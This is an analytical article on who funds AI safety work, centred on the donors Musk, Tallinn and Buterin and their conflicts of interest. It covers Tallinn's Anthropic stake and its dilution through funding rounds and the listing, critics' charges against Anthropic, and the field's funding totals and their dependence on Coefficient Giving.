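Recipients can also voluntarily give donors a say. FLI kept all of its share, but CryptoRelief agreed to return $100 million of the gift to India. This gave Buterin back his influence over that part of the gift, and some of CryptoRelief's money went to Balvi, his own research initiative.

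## Donors who also own AI companies

Musk and Tallinn both own shares in companies that build AI, and those shares could lose much of their value if FLI's campaigns succeeded. Buterin's gift came from a cryptocurrency unrelated to AI.

### Musk, OpenAI and SpaceXAI

In December 2015, eleven months after his gift to FLI, Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. Its backers announced commitments of $1 billion but gave far less. OpenAI said in 2024 that Musk had given it less than $45 million in all, which could still be more than four times his pledge to FLI. The FLI money paid outside academics to study safety, while OpenAI was trying to build advanced AI itself. Its founders hoped a laboratory without shareholders would be more careful than Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014.

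Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his role might conflict with Tesla's work on AI, and later that he had wanted control of the laboratory or a merger with Tesla. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019. Musk, whose donations had bought him no shares in OpenAI, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded. The case went to trial in spring 2026. Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each* reports that two other co-founders testified about their stakes in OpenAI, with Greg Brockman putting his at nearly $30 billion and Ilya Sutskever putting his at about $7 billion.

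Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed FLI's pause letter. A pause would have held back OpenAI while xAI was still hiring. Musk had been warning about AI for years, so he may well have been sincere, but rivals had an easy reason to dismiss his signature. Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* pointed out that he did not sign FLI's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. By then xAI was competing with the leading laboratories.

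SpaceX merged with xAI in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026), so Musk's largest holding now includes the maker of the chatbot Grok. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls the business SpaceXAI and refuses its money. The Musk Foundation gave FLI a further $4 million after the 2015 pledge, but FLI mentions only his early seed funding in its public account of its finances.

### Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

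Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that he joined its second and third funding rounds and came to own 1% of the company. Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, so a 1% stake would have brought him about $6.5 million. CzechCrunch reports that he told the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev he invested in AI companies only to be present and talk to people. Musk, another early DeepMind investor according to Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, similarly said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

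Tallinn also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Dario Amodei, who worked there, but he never put money into it. When Amodei left to start Anthropic, Tallinn contacted him immediately, according to Semafor. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Amodei approached Tallinn while looking for investors in early 2021. The two had known each other for years through MIRI, so both accounts could be true.

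In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. A lead investor usually agrees the price and terms with the company before others join. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* credits him with the whole $124 million, but Moskovitz and others also took part. Reports also differ on Anthropic's value in that round. Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* gives $461 million, while Äripäev gives $623 million. Even if only the higher figure includes the new money, that would not fully explain the gap, because $461 million plus $124 million is $585 million.

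Tallinn invested again in 2022, in a $580 million round led by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Forbes estimates that he paid about $60 million across the two rounds through his investment firm, Metaplanet. That is somewhat more than Musk gave OpenAI, but Tallinn received shares for it.

### How a $60 million investment grew

Tallinn's percentage of Anthropic shrank as the company grew. A company that raises money usually issues new shares. Earlier investors keep the shares they had, but those shares are now a smaller part of the whole, which is called dilution. If a company raises *m* dollars and is worth *V* dollars afterwards, an investor who stays out of the round goes from a share *s* to

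*s* × (1 − *m*/*V*)

Forbes reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and estimates that Tallinn owned 1.15% of the company afterwards. That stake would be worth about $11.1 billion. If the valuation includes the new money, the round multiplied every earlier holder's percentage by about 0.93 (1 − 65/965), so Tallinn would have owned about 1.23% before it. At Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, that stake would have been worth about $4.7 billion.

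The size of Tallinn's original stake isn't public. If all $60 million had gone into the first round, at a valuation of $623 million, he would have started with 9.6%, but he invested part of it later at a higher price. He told Äripäev in 2025 that several later rounds had considerably diluted Metaplanet's stake.

Anthropic's stock market listing diluted Tallinn's stake again. The public offering and a private sale alongside it totaled $107.3 billion, about 7% of the company's value of roughly $1.5 trillion at the time. If nearly all the shares sold were new, his stake fell from 1.15% to about 1.07%, worth about $16 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. That is close to Forbes's figure of $15.6 billion, which implies that he holds about 188 million shares. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes his wealth by about $188 million.

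| Date in 2026 | Share price | Estimated value of Tallinn's stake |
|---|---|---|
| May, private funding round | – | $11.1 billion |
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $15.6 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $21.0 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $18.3 billion |
| 24 November, low point | Below $83 | Below $15.6 billion |
| 4 December | About $120 | About $22.6 billion |

The last row uses Fortune's report that the shares stood about 45% above the offer price.

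All these values depend on Forbes's estimate of the stake. American rules require a prospectus to name outside shareholders only if they hold more than 5%, and Tallinn declined to comment before the listing. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) put his total wealth at €15.5 billion but said estimates of his Anthropic stake differ by billions of euros. The newspaper's 2024 rich list ranked him eighth in Estonia with €474 million. He came first in September 2026 with €10.3 billion, but Äripäev's *Rikaste TOPi võitjal peitub portfellis teisigi suurte äride investeeringuid* (2026) had included Anthropic for the first time, so some of the apparent jump had happened earlier.

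Tallinn also owns a small part of Musk's AI business through Metaplanet, which invested in SpaceX in 2021, when SpaceX was still a rocket and satellite company. Ámbito reports that Tallinn's indirect stake was worth $250 million at the end of 2025 and may have passed $400 million after SpaceX listed.

### When he can sell, and what he might give

Companies usually bar early investors and staff from selling shares for a period after a listing, called a lock-up, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Anthropic's lasts up to six months for employees, and up to a year for its founders and some holders of more than 0.5%. Tallinn is well above that threshold, so he may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all his shares. Lock-ups often let holders give shares to charity if the charity accepts the same ban, but the charity would then have to wait to sell them.

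Once the ban on selling ends, Tallinn should be able to sell his shares much more easily than the charities that received Shiba Inu could sell theirs. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the public offering alone, about five times the value of his stake at the offer price. He could probably sell over some months without making the price collapse. The greater risk is that the price falls before he can sell.

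CzechCrunch reported after the listing that Tallinn had not announced what he would do with the money. His ether pledge expired in 2024. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, though the prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable. If Tallinn gave 80% of his Anthropic shares, the gift would be worth about $12.5 billion at the offer price, or 245 times the $51 million in grants he reported for 2024.

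Press estimates of Jaan Tallinn's giving so far range from $140 million to $150 million. The real figure is probably higher, since his share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announced rounds alone is about $180 million. Either total is only about 1% of the value of his Anthropic shares.

### The argument about money that doesn't care

Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". The reasoning is that a promising laboratory will raise the money it wants anyway, so a worried investor who takes part of the round leaves less of it for people who only want a return. The laboratory would raise no more than it otherwise would have, and it would gain an owner who will press for caution.

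An investor can buy into an AI company without adding to its funding only if other investors would have put in the same money. Tallinn tried to make sure of this with Anthropic, according to Ámbito. Before committing, he asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capital firms, so that he could take another investor's place without increasing the total. Suppose he was ready to invest $30 million. If a venture firm would have paid the same amount for the same shares, his money gave Anthropic nothing extra. If the firm would have paid only $20 million, he gave Anthropic another $10 million to build AI. Collecting rival offers can also raise the share price in a funding round, which lets a company raise more money by selling the same number of shares.

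Tallinn did not expect to profit from Anthropic, according to people who spoke to CNBC, cited by NDTV Profit. If it looked like a bad investment to him, it probably looked doubtful to some profit-seeking investors too, which makes it more likely that his money added to Anthropic's funding instead of just replacing someone else's. Venture capitalists may have been more optimistic than he was. But much of Anthropic's early money came from people close to effective altruism, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, so he may partly have displaced other investors who said they cared about AI risk. Any investors he displaced could also have put their money into another AI company.

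An owner who is worried about AI risk also needs some influence over the company. Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted someone who would represent "the things that I'm worried about". Tallinn also praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, while it dealt with safety concerns, though he did not claim to have caused the delay.

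Shareholders such as Tallinn have little formal power over Anthropic today. Sloan reports that the founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, so the other shareholders combined could not outvote them. Tallinn can still talk to the founders, and he has said he invests for that reason, but they are free to ignore him.

### Whether the investment sped up the race

The main objection is that a new laboratory speeds up the race even if its investors are careful. Tallinn saw this at the time. He thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but also told Semafor, "this is proliferation". Displacing a careless investor does no good if the company would not have started without careful ones, because the alternative might then have been one fewer leading laboratory.

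Anthropic's reason for racing resembles Tallinn's reason for investing. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first". By Coxon's account, they believe that no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely. They assume that someone else will build the technology, much as Tallinn assumed that someone else would fund the laboratory. But a new laboratory usually adds to the competition, whereas one investor can replace another in a funding round.

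In February 2026, that competition led Anthropic to drop a commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safety measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Daily AI Bites. Those competitors can use the same argument about Anthropic.

Tallinn's $60 million probably made little difference to the speed of AI development. Amodei and his colleagues were well-known researchers who could have found money elsewhere, and Anthropic later raised more than a thousand times as much in a single round. Tallinn's reputation may have mattered more, because engineers who feared advanced AI could take some reassurance from the fact that one of the best-known people warning about it had led the first round.

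Tallinn decided in 2023 that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed FLI's letter calling for a pause. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between the companies' private concern and their public efforts to avoid acting on it. He still thought Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but said that perhaps nobody should be doing such work. By then he wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train new models.

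The original plan was to gain influence, so the fortune that followed doesn't show that the plan worked. It does suggest another reason to hold AI shares. They are likely to gain most if AI advances quickly, which is when AI risk work will most need money. This may also explain why Tallinn put $20 million into Situational Awareness, an investment fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, since a stake in a fund gives him no say in how a laboratory behaves. But the gains help only if he can sell in time and knows what to fund, and he has said he isn't sure what he would fund if time were short.

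### A shareholder on FLI's board

FLI refuses donations from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and names Anthropic and SpaceXAI as examples. Tallinn, one of its five directors, has money in both. FLI's wording covers gifts from the companies themselves, so it could apparently accept a donation from Tallinn as an individual, even if he raised the money by selling Anthropic shares.

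According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff develop its policy positions and the board makes sure the positions fit its mission. The board also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which covers Tallinn. Many US charities base such policies on a model from the Internal Revenue Service. Under that model, a director must disclose any financial interest in a proposed deal, then leave the room while the others discuss it and vote.

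The model works well when a charity is considering hiring a director's company, but it is less suited to Tallinn's situation because FLI can affect the value of his shares without doing business with Anthropic. At the offer price, a 1% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost him $156 million, about three times what he gave away in 2024. FLI's public summary of its safeguards does not mention these shares or whether he stands aside when the board discusses Anthropic. Publishing a rule for that case would be a simple improvement.

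There is little sign in Tallinn's public record that his Anthropic shares have made him more lenient. According to doc.surf, he signed the 2023 letter and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, though either proposal could have badly hurt Anthropic. In 2026, when his stake was already worth billions, he gave $1 million to PauseAI Global's campaign for a halt. FLI's leaders have not held back their criticism either, and Tegmark publicly attacked Anthropic just before its stock market listing.

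The conflict may matter more at SFF, where Tallinn has the final say over his own grants. For example, he has pledged $2.2 million to METR, which tests models from companies including Anthropic. He is one of METR's main donors and would become much richer if Anthropic succeeded, though nothing suggests that he has tried to influence METR's findings.

Promising to give away all the proceeds would only partly solve the problem. Tallinn would no longer gain personally from a higher share price, but the charities he supports would. They might hesitate to back a law that could halve the value of their future grants.

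### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began trading, the Center for AI Safety published what it called the MisAnthropic Statement. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good".

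Tallinn had helped to fund and govern the centre, a charity which was now attacking the company that had made him a multibillionaire. He was on the centre's board in December 2023, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, and SFF recommended $1.15 million for the centre in 2024.

The signatories' main complaint was that Anthropic warns that AI might improve itself beyond human control, yet is racing to build such a system first. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic's stock market filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Tegmark, who signed, said the company warned the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that the technology was a competitive advantage. The signatories also accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules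 that suited it. The centre has alleged that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

The charge about the safety pledges is well founded, since Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause even if other companies did not. Whether that was reckless depends on what a pause by one company would achieve. If the others carried on, Anthropic might lose its influence without making anyone safer, which is roughly Kaplan's argument. But a promise that holds only while competitors behave well gives the public little protection during a race, when they would need it most.

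Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September, after Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson had said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and to its policy on when to strengthen safeguards or slow down.

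Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, has defended its lobbying after the press obtained a draft bill it had given to congressional offices. He said Anthropic thinks Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard. He also wants the Commerce Department to be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model that lacks adequate safeguards. He accepted that parts of the draft needed work. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft fell well short of a very strong standard. He thought it a bad sign that Anthropic had offered such a weak bill as a starting point, since opponents would bargain it down further.

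Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, reported that some supporters of the statement feared losing future funding. They could have had several donors in mind. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges to give away 80% of their combined $166 billion, they would donate about $133 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *From OpenAI Rebels to $171 Billion Fortunes*, Anthropic has also set aside about 5% of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund. Those shares would be worth roughly $75 billion at the offer price. Much of this money may go to causes other than AI, but even 1% of it would be about $2 billion, over 30 times what SFF recommended in its 2026 Main Round. People could therefore keep quiet for fear of losing this funding, even if no one threatened them.

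Hendrycks's report is second-hand, and he isn't neutral. His organisation published the statement, and xAI named him as an adviser when it launched in 2023. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, signed the statement.

Tallinn's past grants give critics of Anthropic some reason not to fear him. Mowshowitz received $200,000 of Tallinn's money in 2024 with no conditions. The centre's lobbying arm was missing from SFF's 2026 results, but the freeze on advocacy grants that Habryka described began months before the statement appeared. The founders have not yet given away most of their money, so charities have much less evidence of how the founders would treat a critic.

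## How much of the field these donors pay for, and what critics say

Musk, Tallinn and Buterin now pay for a fairly small part of AI risk work. Musk's money covered about a third of it in 2016. In 2025 Tallinn and FLI, whose money comes mainly from Buterin's gift, together covered about a seventh. Tallinn and FLI spend far more than they used to, but the field has grown faster, largely because of Dustin Moskovitz's funding.

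### Shares of the total

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated in 2017 that groups working explicitly on the danger of superintelligent machines had spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did almost all of the work in 2014. Musk's $10 million pledge was nearly six times the 2014 total. Tallinn's gifts to the two groups, spread evenly over nine years, come to about $100,000 a year, or 6% of that total.

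Musk's pledge took time to reach researchers. CEA made the rough assumption that winners of FLI's grants spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, the $6 million Musk put into the first competition paid for about $2.2 million of work in 2016, or 34% of CEA's estimate of the field's total spending that year. That total includes $1.6 million spent by companies such as Google DeepMind, and excluding them raises Musk's share to about 45%. FLI paid for the research project behind CEA's estimate.

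The totals for 2021 and 2022 have to be added up from what each of the main donors gave. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety since 2017 at about $336 million, an average of just under $50 million a year up to 2023. Open Philanthropy often committed several years' money at once, so its giving was uneven, and it may have given twice the average in 2021 and 2022. The ranges below allow for either amount. The 2022 total also includes about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange funded.

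| Year | Estimated total | Tallinn, through SFF | FLI | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $74–122 million | 16–26% | 5–8% | 65–79% |
| 2022 | $109–157 million | 12–17% | 7–10% | 44–61% |
| 2025 | About $550 million | 5% | 8% | 64% |
| 2026 (expected) | About $1.8 billion | 2% | Under 3% | 55% |

Tallinn's shares for 2021 and 2022 are a little too high because they count all of SFF's grants, including those from other donors or for other causes. FLI's shares measure what it spent, excluding the transfers and unexplained grants of 2022. Buterin's share would be by far the largest in 2021 if it measured what he gave, because FLI raised about $500 million from his tokens, at least four times what the whole field received that year.

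The last two rows are based on the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders with a best guess for each. Its figures add up to about $554 million for 2025. The table adds $46.2 million for FLI, which the Bulletin leaves out, and replaces the guess of $400 million for Coefficient Giving with the organisation's own figure of $351 million. The 2026 total is mostly forecast. It includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors. That figure is double the amount for the first half of the year. FLI's share for 2026 assumes it spends as much as in 2025.

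These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives $111.2 million for 2024. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, is about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. For 2025, Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) uses a strict definition and starts from $220 million. Tallinn's AI grants that year would be 13% of that sum instead of 5%.

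Most of these estimates also leave out the safety teams inside AI companies. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put the cost of four such teams at $19 million to $54 million a year, but the companies have since grown so much that the cost is probably far higher now.

### The largest funder

Open Philanthropy, which added money to the 2015 competition, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

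Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, about ten times Tallinn's share of SFF's 2026 Main Round. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is larger than the combined total of all grants SFF announced from 2019 to 2025, excluding Lightspeed.

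Recipients will spend much of this money later. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving therefore looks somewhat larger relative to a group like FLI when shares are based on commitments rather than spending.

Its staff also influence money that isn't Moskovitz's. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that they advise dozens of other funders, some with billions to give. Moskovitz now gives alongside Tallinn in SFF's 2026 round and in Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka had been planning. Lightcone Commons expects to give about $20 million in 2026. Applicants now have another place to apply, but much of the money comes from the same people.

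### Weiss-Blatt's map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology, has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI and their donors. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried had together put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Buterin's tokens at their recorded value and Open Philanthropy's $336 million would alone add up to that much, though FLI never had the tokens' full value to spend.

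In October 2026 she published a map with a total of about $2.88 billion, of which about $2.03 billion is Coefficient Giving's. The total combines past grants, transfers between related bodies and projected commitments, so it gives a fair idea of how much money this network has attracted or expects, but not of how much has been spent.

Much of the difference comes from commitments. Coefficient Giving's AI grants total roughly $855 million through the end of 2025, if the $336 million covers the years to 2023. In that case, more than half of the $2.03 billion must be money it committed in 2026 or had yet to commit, unless Weiss-Blatt counts kinds of grants that those figures leave out. Part of the 2026 money will pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

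Adding up every transfer counts some money several times. Some of Buterin's gift, for example, went from FLI to the Lightcone Foundation, back to FLI and then on to other charities. An accurate total has to count money at only one point, such as when it reaches the people doing the work.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, has published a much higher count. According to a New York Post article on the count, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a network centred on Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion and has $37.8 billion more in public pledges. That is about twice Weiss-Blatt's total, which already includes money not yet spent. The count almost certainly includes other causes, since only about 12% of Open Philanthropy's first $2.8 billion went to AI safety, and much of the rest went to areas such as global health and farm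 animal welfare.

### Who chooses the questions

The oldest complaint is that a few rich people decide what the field studies. Coefficient Giving partly agrees. In 2025 it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the funding and wrote that other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more worthwhile. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that work.

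Since then Coefficient Giving has grown and begun deciding grants faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Faster decisions help applicants, who have complained about SFF's long rounds, but they give people less chance to object. SFF, by contrast, draws on the opinions of twelve recommenders, though Tallinn decides how much each one counts.

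Defenders of the early donors can answer that public agencies hadn't been funding the field and hardly anyone else was offering money. Musk's gift also broadened the field. In 2014, by CEA's account, about half of the work was broad strategy at Oxford and half was MIRI's mathematical programme, which had little focus on deep learning. By the end of 2016, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes and academic research had become very diverse, mostly with money that came through FLI.

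That reply is weaker now that governments pay for some of the work. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in 2023. The US National Science Foundation announced a two-year, $20 million programme, though Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it. Private donors also used to fill a gap of only a million or two dollars, whereas at $1 billion a year, one organisation's opinion of a research topic can decide whether many people work on it.

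### The charge that donors buy influence

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued on X that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, citing Weiss-Blatt's research as evidence.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. This spending produced a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. More recently, campaigners have turned to the public. ControlAI, a campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million.

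Those numbers support part of what Sacks said, since the group reached a large audience only by paying for it. But view counts don't measure what people believed afterwards, or whether they already distrusted AI because of their jobs, their children or the companies' own warnings. To show that donors manufactured the distrust, Sacks would need evidence that the campaigns changed people's opinions, which a list of who paid whom can't provide.

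Donors and campaigners usually reply that the industry spends more. White, in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, counts more than $400 million in political spending by cryptocurrency and AI companies in the 2026 election cycle. AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* covers a $100 million AI fund launched in 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. FLI's total spending in 2025 was less than half the size of that fund.

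The comparison is rough. White's figure includes cryptocurrency companies, which have their own aims in Congress. The Bull Moose Project attributes to its network more than $611 million in donations to candidates, nearly all of them Democrats, and other political giving. Party donors may care about many issues besides AI, so neither number measures spending on AI policy alone. The industry's larger budget also doesn't mean the donors' influence is harmless. Buterin's objection to well-funded political campaigns, for instance, would apply whichever side spent more.

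Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its advice to donors that the source of money matters in politics. It argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from visibly right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy from European donors. It also says that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. If so, a field that depends on Moskovitz will tend to look partisan even when its arguments are not, and money from other donors can matter more than its share of funding suggests. Coefficient Giving estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last dollars Good Ventures gives to AI safety. It has an interest in recruiting donors, so this estimate may be too high.

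Public records are a better answer to the suspicion of hidden influence. SFF publishes the donor, recipient and amount for each recommended grant, and Coefficient Giving lists many but not all of its grants. Critics can trace the funding in detail largely because of such lists. FLI has a weaker defence because its grants in 2022 included $180.9 million to recipients that nobody outside has identified.

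### Income that depends on markets

A field funded by tokens and shares can lose its income quickly. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and shut in November, when the exchange behind it went bankrupt. Recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August that year. Groups that had already hired people because of a grant could owe the money back, which is worse than losing a promised payment.

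Tallinn's giving through SFF fell only slightly in 2022, even though his pledge depended on the price of ether, while FLI lost more than a quarter of its money that year. A pledge in dollars doesn't guarantee steady funding either. In 2017 CEA warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the academic grants that Musk's pledge supported were due to end.

The current funding boom may not last. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving described a recent increase as a one-off surge, though Coefficient Giving wrote in a 2026 post that it aims to keep growing as long as it finds good opportunities. Multi-year grants such as Epoch's give a group time to adjust if funding falls, but they don't protect the organisations that would have applied next.

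### Keeping a funder happy

Groups may also avoid criticising whoever pays them. This is hard to measure because people who keep quiet leave no record. The fears that Hendrycks reported during the dispute over Anthropic are second-hand. Many of Coefficient Giving's top recipients want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Independence is one obvious reason, although Coefficient Giving presents this limit mainly as a way to build a broader coalition.

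At present, not every group can get at least half of its money from funders other than Coefficient Giving. Those funders gave about $200 million in the 2025 estimate. If every group had insisted on that share, Coefficient Giving could have placed at most another $200 million, well short of the $351 million it committed. It has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, which gives groups a reason to look for such donors. Tallinn and FLI also help, since a group that loses Moskovitz's support can still ask them for money.

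### The new money from AI companies

In Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that AI safety should diversify its funding before newly rich AI company employees start donating. Their money could reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz but would tie the field more closely to the companies it studies.

Anthropic has announced the largest plans. On 18 October 2026 it proposed a Public Benefit Fund, starting with 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above an undisclosed baseline. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026) reports that the fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme to match employees' gifts would together devote roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. Before the listing,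 Reuters reported possible valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which would make those shares worth $300 billion to $400 billion on paper.

The fund will be a company owned by Anthropic rather than a charity, so that it can give in more ways. It could donate to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, and Anthropic has named workers who lose their jobs to AI as one concern. The fund may not use its shares to pay for lobbying or political donations in any country, which would rule out direct support for the sort of campaign for AI laws that Tallinn has funded. Research and education look eligible, but Anthropic has not yet published rules for charities that do both research and lobbying. The announced ban does not cover what the founders and employees do with their own shares.

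The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has begun giving too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects it to put about $250 million in 2026 into what it calls AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only part of that is AI risk work in the sense used here. Musk's latest promise, which is unrelated to AI risk, is to give one SpaceX share to every child in America in 2027. Reuters put the cost at about $11 billion, more than a thousand times his 2015 pledge to FLI.

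Chuzeville modelled how much of the new wealth could reach AI safety in the strict sense, as a scenario rather than a forecast. In the central case, the money available rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, with 54% coming from Anthropic's founders and the rest from the OpenAI Foundation. The field can use only $920 million well in the first year because it lacks the people and organisations to spend more, and about $20 billion in unspent money accumulates by 2032. The result depends heavily on the value of the founders' pool, which Chuzeville put at $78.3 billion in July, and a fall in AI shares would reduce both sources at once.
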